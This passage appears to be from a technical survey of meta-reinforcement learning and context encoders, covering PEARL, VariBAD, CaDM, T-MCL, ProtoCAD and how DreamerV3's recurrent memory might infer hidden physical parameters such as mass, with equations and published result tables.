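PEARL begins its practice episodes in a new task by drawing one ĉ from the prior and acting for a whole episode as if that value were correct. It then updates the posterior with the resulting transitions, draws a new ĉ and tries again. This strategy, called posterior sampling, lets the agent follow one guess long enough to test it. Rakelly and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated point robot that had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only near the goal. PEARL began to adapt after about five attempts on average. A version with a single deterministic ĉ could not solve the task, because its only randomness came from individual actions, which did not produce a sustained search.

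For the cart that must reach its target speed in one push, posterior sampling picks one of the two possible masses at random and applies 2 N or 4 N accordingly. Its average squared error in speed is about three times that of the cautious 2.4 N push, because it commits to one mass and ignores the possibility that the other is correct. The push does reveal the mass, so the next attempt should go well. Posterior sampling therefore suits an agent that has many attempts, but not one that has only a single attempt.

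Posterior sampling can also waste steps within an episode. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a 5 × 5 grid that contains a hidden goal. A posterior-sampling agent picks a possible goal cell, takes the shortest path there and, if it finds nothing, picks another, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. A Bayes-optimal agent, one that solves the Bayes-adaptive MDP, searches the remaining cells systematically. From its second 15-step episode, the Bayes-optimal agent does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start, whereas posterior sampling takes six episodes to do so. Like RMA's fully informed teacher, a posterior-sampling agent also never makes a test push just to gain information, because it acts as if it already knew the task.

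### VariBAD and a belief that changes at every step

VariBAD is designed to learn the Bayes-optimal behaviour. Its encoder is a recurrent network that updates a Gaussian belief over ĉ after every step, and the policy receives the mean and variance of that belief instead of a sample from it. The policy can therefore act differently when the belief is uncertain. For example, it could apply 2.4 N if the belief is split evenly between the cart's possible masses, and 2 N or 4 N if the belief strongly favours one of them. Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy to maximise reward over the whole trial, which may span several episodes, so an action that yields only information can be worthwhile if the information raises later rewards.

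A separate network, the decoder, provides the encoder's training signal. At each step t, the encoder and decoder together maximise

E[log p(whole trial | ĉ)] − KL(q(ĉ | history up to t) ‖ q(ĉ | history up to t − 1)),

where the expectation is over samples of ĉ from the current belief. The first term rewards accurate prediction of every state and reward in the trial, including those after step t, given the actions. The second penalises changes to the belief that do not improve the predictions enough. Predicting the future matters because an encoder that only had to reproduce the past could succeed by storing it, without inferring anything about states the agent has yet to visit. At test time the decoder is no longer needed.

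In the grid, VariBAD performed almost optimally from the third episode, averaged over 20 training runs. Its decoder predicted no reward in cells the agent had searched, and the variance of the belief dropped close to zero once the agent found the goal. On four locomotion benchmarks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL did well only from the third. PEARL was not designed to do well in the first episode, so this difference mainly reflects the methods' different goals. VariBAD trains less efficiently than PEARL because its policy learns only from fresh data. Zintgraf and colleagues also warn that in a task unlike the training tasks, the encoder's inference will be wrong and the policy may not respond properly to the resulting belief.

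### Labels, predictions or rewards as the training signal

An encoder needs a loss that is lowest when the encoder distinguishes between contexts. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes three choices: regression to the true context, self-supervised prediction such as dynamics modelling, and the agent's returns. VariBAD uses prediction and RL² uses returns. PEARL's critic loss is closest to using returns, because it trains the encoder to keep whatever information helps predict future reward.

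*VariBAD* reports that passing the policy's gradient into the encoder was usually unnecessary and slowed training. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also argues for keeping the policy's gradients out of the encoder, because they are unstable and would tie the encoding to whatever the policy currently does. It says PEARL lets policy gradients through, but PEARL's encoder receives the critic's gradients, not the policy's.

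In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) argue the opposite. They argue that the policy's loss should shape the encoder, because an agent that must perform well in its first episode with a fixed policy needs only the information that policy can use. They compared two agents whose encoders converted up to 20 transitions into a two-number ĉ. The predictive agent trained its encoder to predict the next state and then froze it, while the joint agent trained its encoder and policy together. Only the environment's physics varied. In the table, 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is the score of an agent trained only on the default physics.

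| Environment | Hidden parameter | Joint, interpolation | Predictive, interpolation | Joint, extrapolation | Predictive, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Time between states | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | Length | 1.01 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| MountainCar | Engine power | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Torso mass | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

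The joint agent scores higher in three of the four environments, though only slightly on Cartpole, and it scores much lower on MountainCar. The MountainCar encoding can evidently contain more information about the context and still lead to worse behaviour. When Ndir and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the true engine power from ĉ, the mean squared error was 15.9 with the joint encoder and 24.9 with the other encoder.

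On Ant, the agent that received the true torso mass did worst, worse even than the agent with no context. Training lasted only 30,000 steps, a tiny fraction of what RMA's teacher used, so the Ant scores may reflect how quickly each agent starts to learn more than how well it could eventually perform.

### Recurrent hypernetworks

An encoder that can learn from the agent's reward may not need a separate task-inference objective. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing recurrent learners trained on reward alone with methods that had such an objective. The strongest learner combined a recurrent network, which reads the history, with a hypernetwork, which turns the recurrent network's memory into the weights of a small policy. That policy maps the current state to an action. The context can therefore change the whole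 policy, whereas in PEARL and VariBAD it is only an extra input to a policy whose weights are the same for every task.

The dedicated methods included encoders trained on known task labels and a version of VariBAD with its own hypernetwork. Every method got the same tuning, with five learning rates and three training runs for each. This matters because an earlier study that favoured recurrent learners had given them extra tuning.

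| Test | Recurrent hypernetwork against dedicated task inference |
|---|---|
| Three grid searches for a goal | Highest final return and fastest learning on all three |
| Ant and Cheetah, run forwards or backwards | Higher by a wide margin on both |
| Cheetah, run at a target speed | Higher by a small margin |
| Walker, 65 randomised physics coefficients | About equal, with label-trained encoders slightly ahead |
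| Minecraft, long-term memory | Significantly higher than VariBAD with a hypernetwork |
| Meta-World ML10, unseen manipulation tasks | 17.2% success against 13.9% for VariBAD with a hypernetwork |

Results on Meta-World varied too much to support a conclusion. In a smaller experiment on a grid, adding a task-inference objective to the reward objective made the hypernetwork agent perform worse.

Good performance therefore does not require dedicated inference, but a plain recurrent network is not enough. Without the hypernetwork, the recurrent network was a weak baseline on the locomotion tasks, partly because its policy received the current state only through the recurrent memory. When Beck and colleagues also fed the state directly to the policy, returns rose considerably and matched the hypernetwork's on two locomotion tasks. The comparison leaves out PEARL, and nearly all the hypernetwork's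 wins came on tasks that vary the reward or goal.

*SplAgger* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested PEARL's way of combining evidence in isolation. It placed the product of Gaussians inside a hypernetwork agent trained on reward. The resulting agent was unstable on one locomotion task and failed to learn the best policy on two memory tasks. Simpler methods that ignore order did better. Taking the maximum over the transitions beat a recurrent network in the Minecraft test, although it lost to one in a planning game. The agent with the best results overall combined an order-independent summary with a recurrent one. Even if the true posterior doesn't depend on order, a network that ignores order is not necessarily the easiest to train.

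### Newer comparisons

The comparisons discussed so far date from 2019 to 2024, and the field has since moved towards larger memories trained end to end. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces memory-based methods from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist agent.

In *MATE*, Hwang and colleagues keep PEARL's central idea but drop the Gaussians. They turn each transition into a vector, add the vectors up and train everything on reward. PEARL's product of Gaussians is a special case of this sum, because multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions and precision-weighted means. On four locomotion benchmarks, two of which varied the physics, the sum performed about as well as an LSTM and a transformer, and on Meta-World it did better. Each new step takes the same small amount of computation however long the history is, whereas a transformer's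 computation per step grows with the history.

Hwang and colleagues also prove that a sum can retain everything the optimal policy needs if the memory has 2nT + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of values in a transition and T is the number of steps. A walker with 17 sensor readings and 6 motors has n = 41, so the guarantee would require 16,401 dimensions for a 200-step episode. The experiments used networks with a hidden size of 256, so the guarantee does not explain their good results.

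*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) replaced the recurrent memory with a small model whose weights take a gradient step at every time step, including at test time. The agent, also trained on reward alone, succeeded more than half the time on Meta-World task families absent from training, well ahead of RL², PEARL, VariBAD and several transformer agents. However, the baselines ran with their default settings and did not include hypernetworks. Switching off the online updates greatly reduced performance when the agent had to discover a hidden goal, but made little difference when it could see the goal and only had to recognise the kind of task.

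### When the reward varies and the physics does not

Five of PEARL's six benchmarks vary the reward by changing the direction, speed or goal that the agent should aim for, and only one randomises physical parameters. One of VariBAD's four locomotion tasks also randomises physical parameters, but none of the benchmarks in *METTA* do. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that the methods would work on a robot that must infer mass or friction.

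One reason is that a cautious policy is useless when the reward varies. If half the tasks reward running forwards and half reward running backwards, no single direction suits both, so any agent that infers the task easily outperforms one that doesn't. When the physics varies, a compromise often works, as the robust policy did in RMA's simulated tests. Both hypernetwork studies found little difference between methods on the Walker task, where the physics varies. Neither tested a policy without memory, so it is unclear whether all the methods identified the physics or whether the physics hardly mattered.

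An agent must observe rewards to infer a hidden goal, and a deployed robot usually receives none. An encoder that infers physics can use states and actions alone, as the encoders of Ndir and colleagues do. Nearly every forceful movement also gives some information about the physics, whereas an agent may find a hidden goal only by reaching it. Posterior sampling should therefore waste fewer steps when inferring physics than it does in the grid, though a wrong first guess can still make a robot fall.

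A task-inference module that identifies goals can be reused on robots with different bodies. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a module on an agent with simplified dynamics, freezes it and reuses it on four simulated robots. This works because a target speed means the same thing for all of them. An encoder that infers extra mass would have to be retrained for each robot, because the effect of mass on motion depends on the robot's body.

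Grigsby and colleagues treat the two kinds of context separately. They start from an agent that learns a wide range of behaviours without rewards and takes its objective as an input vector. A second vector, from an encoder trained by prediction, describes the dynamics. They tested this on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to imitate recorded human motion. Without the encoder, training under varied wind and gravity raised the tracking error from 117.2 to 132.7 on dynamics from the training distribution. Adding the encoder lowered the error to 121.5, reversing about 70% of the increase. The encoder helped much less outside the training distribution, where it reduced the error from 151.6 to 145.9.

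## How is a context encoder built into a learned dynamics model?

An ordinary learned dynamics model receives only the current state and action, so across environments with different masses or frictions it can only learn a compromise between their dynamics. In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) added a third input, a context vector ĉ that a separate encoder computes from recent transitions. Their method, CaDM, and its immediate successors predate DreamerV3 and matter today mainly because later methods reuse the design and cite the results.

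### An earlier approach: adapting the model's weights

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, changed the model itself instead of giving it another input. Before each action, their method GrBAL takes one gradient step on the last M transitions:

θ′ = θ + α · ∇ (1/M) Σ log p(sₘ₊₁ | sₘ, aₘ; θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and α for the step size. The agent plans with θ′, acts, and then restores θ. Training minimises the error of θ′, not θ, on the K transitions that follow, so it finds weights that a single step can improve. M and K were between 10 and 32. A sister method, ReBAL, uses a recurrent network and adapts through its hidden state.

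Nagabandi and colleagues trained GrBAL on about 30 minutes of random driving by a small six-legged robot on each of three surfaces. On those surfaces, GrBAL followed paths about as well as an ordinary model, but it did much better when the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope or pulled a load, none of which had occurred in training. It also beat an ordinary model that took the same gradient steps but had not been trained to adapt through them.

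Lee and colleagues doubted that one gradient step or one hidden-state update could capture enough about the environment, because a single network would have to adapt and predict at once. CaDM splits these tasks between a context encoder and a dynamics model.

### The encoder and its losses

CaDM's encoder is a small feedforward network that takes the last 5 or 10 transitions as input and outputs a vector of ten numbers, ĉ. The forward model f receives ĉ along with the current state and action. The encoder needs no labels, because it is trained by backpropagating the forward model's prediction error through ĉ.

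However, nothing guarantees that ĉ will describe the context. A running robot repeats its stride, so a summary of its last few states may help an imperfect model predict the next one, even if the summary contains nothing about the robot's mass. Part of CaDM's defence is its input: the encoder reads changes in state instead of the states themselves, which Lee and colleagues found to improve performance. The rest is in the loss:

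L = −(1/M) Σ [ log f(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, ĉₜ) + β · log b(sᵢ | sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ, ĉₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the M transitions that start at time t (M is 5 or 10), b is a second model that predicts backwards, and β is between 0.25 and 1.

The multi-step sum uses one ĉ, computed at time t, for all M predictions, and each prediction starts from its own true state. Encoding the robot's mass in ĉ helps with all of these predictions, while a copy of the state at time t would be redundant for the first, because f already receives that state, and out of date for the last.

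The backward model predicts the state before an action from the state after it. In the cart example, the forward model adds to the speed an amount proportional to force divided by mass, and the backward model subtracts the same amount, so both need the mass. Lee and colleagues argue that the backward task keeps the encoder from focusing too narrowly on the forward transitions it has seen. The backward task guards against copying less well than the multi-step sum does, because its first target is the state at time t, where the encoder's window ends, and a record of recent motion could help to predict that state. The later targets lie beyond the window, which makes such a record less useful overall.

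On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the full loss earned more reward in the most distant test conditions than one-step prediction or forward prediction alone. But the loss doesn't penalise ĉ for carrying irrelevant information. In *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Gong and Tao (2022) plotted CaDM's vectors for a pendulum and found no clear clusters by environment. They attributed this to leftover information about past states and actions. Their method, RIA, adds a loss that pulls together vectors from the same trajectory and pushes apart those from different ones. If swapping two vectors hardly changes the model's predictions, RIA treats them as coming from the same environment and pulls them together too.

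### Planning with the context vector

CaDM chooses actions by planning instead of using a policy network. At each time step, the encoder computes ĉ from the latest real transitions, and the planner samples candidate action sequences, usually 200, each 30 steps long. The forward model predicts where each sequence leads, and a reward function supplied by the designers scores the results. The planner then resamples around the best sequences, executes the first action of the refined plan, and repeats the process at the next step. Planning doesn't use the backward model.

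The planner has no measure of how uncertain ĉ is and, like RMA and PEARL, never makes a test push just to gain information.

### What CaDM achieved

Lee and colleagues ran experiments on six simulated tasks. For HalfCheetah, they multiplied the body's mass and the joints' damping by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 in training. The "moderate" test used factors of 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.6, and the "extreme" test used 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.8, so both tests measure extrapolation. Lee and colleagues did not test interpolation. The closest result is performance in the training contexts, but that uses the same list of factors as training.

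The strongest baseline was PETS, an ensemble of five probabilistic networks with no context input. The table shows its average return over five runs, with and without CaDM's encoder and losses.

| Task | Training contexts | Moderate test | Extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 194 → 196 | 171 → 187 | 143 → 149 |
| Pendulum | −577 → −537 | −986 → −706 | −1,221 → −1,098 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,347 → 8,264 | 2,020 → 7,087 | 1,422 → 4,662 |
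| HalfCheetah, one motor disabled | 1,847 → 3,295 | 1,917 → 2,619 | 1,228 → 1,294 |
| Ant | 1,183 → 2,848 | 1,075 → 2,121 | 857 → 1,201 |
| SlimHumanoid | 1,340 → 1,372 | 759 → 904 | 810 → 815 |

The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, where the agent kept 86% of its training-context return in the moderate test with CaDM, compared with 46% without it. CaDM also nearly doubled the return in the training contexts, so the encoder helps the agent tell familiar conditions apart as well as cope with new ones. In the extreme test, the gains on CartPole, SlimHumanoid and the disabled HalfCheetah were within the spread between runs. In the published mass ranges for Ant, the "moderate" values are farther from the training values than the "extreme" ones are, so the two labels may be swapped.

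History alone did not produce these gains. A plain model that received the last ten transitions as extra inputs did worse on HalfCheetah than the same model without them (1,301 against 1,561 in the training contexts). The model with history also lacked CaDM's multi-step and backward losses, so CaDM's advantage over it could come from the encoder, those losses, or both. On CartPole, widening the training range improved CaDM's performance in unseen conditions but did not improve the plain model's.

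In CaDM's HalfCheetah tests, GrBAL scored 117 and ReBAL 1,087, both below the plain model. But GrBAL beat an ordinary model in all of Nagabandi and colleagues' simulated tests. Those tests collected 64,000 steps in each round of HalfCheetah training, while CaDM's collected about 10,000, so GrBAL may have had too little data in CaDM's tests.

No baseline received the true parameters, so the results do not show how much of the possible benefit CaDM captured. Smirnov and colleagues, who list CaDM among the context-aware predictors, warn that a benchmark does not necessarily test context inference just because its dynamics are randomised.

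### Giving the context vector to a model-free policy

Lee and colleagues also fed ĉ to a policy trained with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm. On the pendulum, this raised the average return from −1,113 to −280 in the moderate test and from −1,357 to −426 in the extreme test. On HalfCheetah, the return rose from 808 to 1,224 in the moderate test and from 574 to 1,021 in the extreme test. These gains are uncertain because the standard deviations were around 600. The return on CartPole hardly changed, since plain PPO already scored close to the maximum.

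A PPO policy with a PEARL-style encoder trained on reward scored only 642 in HalfCheetah's moderate test. Training the encoder on prediction worked better here, but Ndir and colleagues later got better results in three of their four environments by training it with the policy.

### Several prediction heads instead of one

Some contexts differ in kind, such as which leg of a four-legged robot is disabled. The same action moves the robot to quite different places depending on the leg, and the average of those places may be somewhere it never goes. *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces T-MCL, a method that gives the dynamics model three output layers, or heads, on top of a shared network.

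For each set of ten transitions from one trajectory, T-MCL computes every head's prediction loss and trains only the best head:

L = minₕ [ −(1/M) Σ log fₕ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, ĉ) ].

A head that starts out slightly better on heavy robots receives more data from heavy robots and improves further, so the heads specialise without labels. On a cart-and-pole task with four masses, one head received 95% of the trajectories with the lightest mass, another received all of those with the next mass, and the third received nearly all of those with the two heaviest. Judging the heads on one transition at a time did not make them specialise. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, each head received about the same share of the data whatever the robot's mass.

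At test time, the planner uses the head with the lowest squared error over roughly the last ten transitions. This is the most probable head if the noise is Gaussian and equal for every head, and all heads are equally likely beforehand. For the cart, with one head for each mass, this rule would be wrong as often as the belief update. The heads also receive ĉ, which is trained with CaDM's additional losses and can adjust predictions within a group.

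On HalfCheetah with unseen masses, T-MCL achieved an average return of 19,280, compared with 2,224 for PETS. Averaging the heads instead of choosing one removed much of the gain. Removing ĉ did too, although T-MCL still beat PETS without it. Three heads worked best, because a larger number split similar environments between heads. Guo and colleagues object that having to choose a head makes the method hard to use where conditions keep changing.

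In these tests CaDM did not consistently beat PETS, which Seo and colleagues attribute to the small number of training environments. They trained HalfCheetah with four different masses, whereas CaDM's original test combined five mass factors with five damping factors. An encoder apparently needs to train on many contexts before it can generalize to new ones between or beyond them.

### Which recurrent models these papers tested

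Seo and colleagues compared T-MCL with five methods:

- PETS, which has neither context nor memory
- GrBAL, which has no context vector and adapts by gradient steps
- ReBAL, the only recurrent dynamics model
- CaDM combined with PETS
- PEARL, a model-free agent with its own context encoder

Neither paper tested Dreamer or any other agent built on an RSSM. Both used ReBAL, a single-layer LSTM, as their only recurrent baseline. They therefore show that explicit context beat one recurrent model, which may have had too little data in CaDM's tests.

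A later paper by Wang, Mu and colleagues (2022), *Prototypical context-aware dynamics generalization for high-dimensional model-based reinforcement learning*, cites CaDM for the claim that simple updates to a recurrent latent state are insufficient to capture context. Lee and colleagues had only called it "questionable" whether such updates are sufficient. However, an appendix to the 2022 paper contains evidence for the recurrent model. It compares average returns under unseen dynamics when agents receive states instead of images. The first three columns reuse scores reported by Guo and colleagues, and ProtoCAD is Wang and colleagues' method.

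| Task | CaDM | T-MCL | RIA | Dreamer | ProtoCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −714 | −691 | −588 | −576 | −526 |
| Ant | 1,660 | 2,995 | 3,298 | 4,636 | 5,309 |
| Hopper | 845 | 999 | 1,057 | 2,107 | 2,198 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,877 | 9,040 | 10,859 | 4,701 | 5,410 |
| HalfCheetah, one motor disabled | 3,656 | 3,999 | 4,819 | 4,593 | 4,125 |
| SlimHumanoid | 859 | 2,099 | 2,433 | 14,735 | 16,732 |

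Dreamer has no separate encoder, yet it beats CaDM and T-MCL on five of the six tasks. Its advantage may come from learning a policy rather than from inferring context better, since CaDM, T-MCL and RIA instead search for actions at every step. This search probably limited their scores on SlimHumanoid. In CaDM's own tests, plain PPO with no history or context scored 3,761 and 2,752 on that task in unseen conditions, more than any of the three planners in the table. On HalfCheetah, however, RIA scored more than twice as high as Dreamer.

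### From states to images

CaDM assumes that the agent observes the state and can compute the reward from predicted states. With camera images, a single frame does not show speed, and a planner would have to predict and score pixels. Wang and colleagues replaced Dreamer's RSSM with a version of CaDM for images, but the resulting agent failed to learn a useful policy.

ProtoCAD keeps the RSSM and extracts the context from its latent state. A linear layer projects that state to a short vector, and the model compares the vector with 50 or 100 learned reference vectors, called prototypes. It then averages the prototypes, using the similarities to set the weights. The actor and critic receive this average, the projected vector and the latent state.

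The training signal again relies on context staying constant. ProtoCAD makes two randomly shifted copies of a 50-step image sequence, runs the RSSM on both, and trains the prototype weights in one half to match those in the other. The robot's pose changes between the halves while its mass stays the same. This loss also updates the RSSM, which matters because the extra layer cannot recover context that the latent state has discarded.

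ProtoCAD's mean score was 13.2% higher than Dreamer's on eight image-based control tasks with masses or damping outside the training range, with five runs per task. It scored 538 against Dreamer's 451 on Cheetah Run, but the two were nearly equal on Hopper Stand (830 against 818). Better context inference may explain only part of the gain, because ProtoCAD also clearly outperformed DreamerV2 on standard tasks in which the physics never varied.

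### Later methods that inherit the design

The most direct descendant is DALI, from *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025). DALI trains a window encoder by forward prediction and feeds its output into DreamerV3. Other methods still condition on past transitions but extend the short window. In *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a visual world model with frozen weights attends to up to 256 stored transitions. *LeMémoire* (2026) also draws on transitions from earlier episodes in the same world.

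## How can DreamerV3's recurrent state come to hold hidden context?

DreamerV3 has no context encoder and receives no labels for the environment's physics. If it adapts to a hidden mass, its world model must have learned to keep information about that mass in memory as a by-product of learning to predict. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues did not design the agent specifically for hidden physics, but to handle more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, without retuning (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023).

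Hafner and colleagues revised the paper in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. The revision changed how the agent handles its memory in training, so results from the two versions may differ. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the next agent, Dreamer 4, which replaces the RSSM with a transformer.

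### How an observation reaches the memory

The RSSM represents each moment with two vectors. The deterministic state h is the memory, and the stochastic state z describes the current observation x. At each step t, the model computes:

- **Memory:** hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- **Prior:** ẑₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ), a prediction of z before the observation arrives
- **Posterior:** zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), the value of z once the observation has arrived

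Three output networks, or heads, then use h and z together:

- **Decoder:** x̂ₜ ~ p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ), which reconstructs the observation
- **Reward head:** r̂ₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- **Continuation head:** n̂ₜ ~ p(nₜ | hₜ, zₜ), where nₜ is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise

Hafner and colleagues call the network behind the posterior an encoder, but it reads one observation at a time, so it is not a context encoder. The memory update f is a gated recurrent unit, a network with learned gates that set how much of each stored value to keep. In the default 200-million-parameter model, h contains 8,192 numbers. The stochastic state z is a set of discrete variables, each with 64 possible values.

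An observation affects h only through z, which changes h one step later. The prior depends on h alone, so to predict correctly how a heavy robot will move before seeing it move, the model must already have information about its weight in h.

### The training loss

Training minimises the following loss, summed over the steps of a recorded sequence:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep, where

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(nₜ | hₜ, zₜ),

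L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]),

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ]).

The KL term is the gap between posterior and prior, so it measures how much the observation changed the model's prediction of z. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its argument as a constant during training. L_dyn and L_rep therefore have the same value but different effects. L_dyn trains the memory and the prior to predict z better, while L_rep changes z to make it easier to predict.

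Giving the two terms different weights is called KL balancing. Hafner and colleagues introduced it in DreamerV2, and *MuDreamer* (2024) describes its purpose as encouraging an accurate prior. KL balancing matters for hidden context because the model can reduce the KL divergence for a heavy robot's movements in two ways. It can infer that the robot is heavy and predict the movements, or it can leave the unpredictable details out of z. The tenfold difference between the two terms' weights favours inference. In the first version of the DreamerV3 paper the difference was fivefold, because L_dyn had a weight of 0.5.

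The max(1, …) implements a technique called free bits. When the KL at a step is below 1 nat, both terms are constant and provide no gradient. This prevents a degenerate solution in which z is easy to predict because it carries almost no information. In the first version's experiments, KL balancing substantially sped up learning, and free bits prevented overfitting in simple environments.

### One episode with a cart of unknown mass

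In the earlier example, the cart weighs either 1 kg or 2 kg. Here, x is the measured change in its speed after each 1 N push. After the first push, h contains the action but nothing about the mass, so the best prior spreads its probability over readings near both 0.05 and 0.10 m/s, with an average of 0.075 m/s.

Suppose the reading is 0.12 m/s. The posterior records it in z, and the KL measures how far the posterior is from the prior. At the next step, f receives the old h, which contains the push, and z, which contains the result, so it can compare command with outcome as a context encoder does. By Bayes' rule, this reading shifts the odds to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the light cart. If f has learned to store something equivalent to these odds in h, the next prior will average about 0.086 m/s, and further pushes will refine it.

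Training rewards f for computing a belief about the mass, though only indirectly, through better predictions. For this cart, a model that ignores the mass loses on average about 0.11 nats of predictive accuracy at every push, or about 7 nats over a 64-step training sequence. A model that performs ideal Bayesian inference loses at most ln 2, about 0.7 nats, over the whole sequence. Gradients flow back through the recurrent steps, so every later improvement in the sequence helps train the update that stored the mass.

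The revised version of DreamerV3 may add a second incentive to store hidden context. In the first version, the world model, critic and actor shared no gradients. For the revision, Hafner and colleagues tested the agent after stopping reward and value predictions from shaping the world model's representations, which implies that the critic's errors normally do shape them. The recurrent state h could then encode a mass that affects rewards far in the future, even if that mass hardly changes the next observation. This incentive is probably the weaker one, because the agent's performance across 14 tasks depended mainly on reconstructing observations.

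### Why the mass may never enter the memory

The argument from prediction loss assumes that the cart's 0.11 nats affect the loss, but free bits can prevent this. The 1-nat threshold applies to the total surprise at each step. In a robot with a camera or many joints, other unpredictable details may keep the total above 1 nat, and the effect of mass then counts in full. The cart has only one noisy reading per step, and the posterior can put up to 1 nat of information about that reading into z without penalty, so h does not need to predict it.

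The decoder adds almost no pressure to store the mass in h. For inputs that are lists of numbers, its loss is half the squared error, after a transformation that leaves small values nearly unchanged. Predicting 0.075 m/s when the correct average is 0.10 therefore adds only about 0.0003 to the loss. The decoder can also get the measurement from z, so it doesn't need the mass. An RSSM could thus reconstruct every reading adequately without storing the mass in h. This follows from the form of the loss, but Hafner and colleagues did not test it. If this is right, changing the sensors' units could affect whether DreamerV3 infers a hidden parameter.

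A related weakness is that the prior predicts only one step ahead. A slight drag may barely change a robot's next position but greatly change its position a hundred steps later. VariBAD's decoder, by contrast, has to predict the whole trial. But predicting further can also hurt performance. Rimon and colleagues tested VariBAD in a simulated building where every room had its own hidden goal, and it collected more reward when its decoder predicted only about ten transitions around the current step. That result may not apply to physical properties such as a robot's mass, which, unlike a goal three rooms away, matters throughout the episode.

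Besides context, h must track whatever else a single observation leaves out, such as speed in a still image or progress through a task. It holds 8,192 numbers, so it probably has room for a handful of physical parameters. A more likely problem is that f updates h at every step and can overwrite a stored mass. Training discourages this only if losing the mass would make predictions worse within the same training sequence.

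### Evidence from before the training window

DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps. These are longer than the histories that the context encoders of RMA and CaDM receive, but an episode may last for hundreds or thousands of steps. The RSSM's ability to learn longer memories depends on the value of h at the start of each sequence.

In the first version, Hafner and colleagues sampled sequences from anywhere in the recorded data and did not mention saving the memory with them. Rimon and colleagues point out that when Dreamer encodes a random window, it discards all the evidence about the task that the agent gathered before the window began. The world model must then infer the context again from an empty state, so it practices inferring context quickly but never practices remembering a clue for more than 64 steps. At deployment, h runs without interruption from the start of the episode,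 so the agent may use its memory over much longer periods than it trained on.

The revised version stores h and z in the replay buffer as the agent collects data. Each training sequence starts from these stored states, so evidence from before the sequence can still influence predictions within it. The stored states become outdated as the network's weights change, but training replaces them with newly computed ones each time it revisits a step. On average, it revisits each step about 512 times in the robot-control benchmarks and 32 times in Minecraft.

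Storing the states does not fully solve the problem, because gradients still stop at the start of the window. Suppose the agent pushes the cart briefly, lets it coast for 100 steps and then pushes it again. No training window contains both sets of pushes. If the stored h contains the mass, the later window can train the model to use it. But the gradient from the later pushes cannot reach the earlier ones, so it cannot train the model to store the mass there. The model would have to learn to store it from other sequences in which the pushes are closer together, and the gates would then have to preserve the value while the cart coasts. The revised paper doesn't test how well this works for hidden physics.

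MAMBA, which Rimon and colleagues built on DreamerV3, avoids the problem by encoding everything from the first step. They compared it with DreamerV3 in a task where a simulated arm had three attempts to find and reach the same hidden goal. Both agents earned similar returns on the first attempt, but MAMBA earned more on the second and third, as expected if it retained the goal better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of encoding from the first step, because MAMBA also received the reward and the current time as inputs. In addition, the hidden context in this task was a goal rather than a physical parameter.

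### What probes find in predictive models

Probes can test whether learning to predict leaves information about physical parameters in a model's state. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, drag and stiffness. They trained small transformer models to predict what happens next, then froze them and tried to read each parameter from the internal state with a linear probe. Most of their models predict learned image features instead of reconstructing images, so they are not RSSMs, but the training signal is similar.

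The table gives R² after 16 steps that include contact with the object. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

| Inputs | Prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Image features | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Image features | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Image features, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
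| Images, finger motion, touch | Image features, finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
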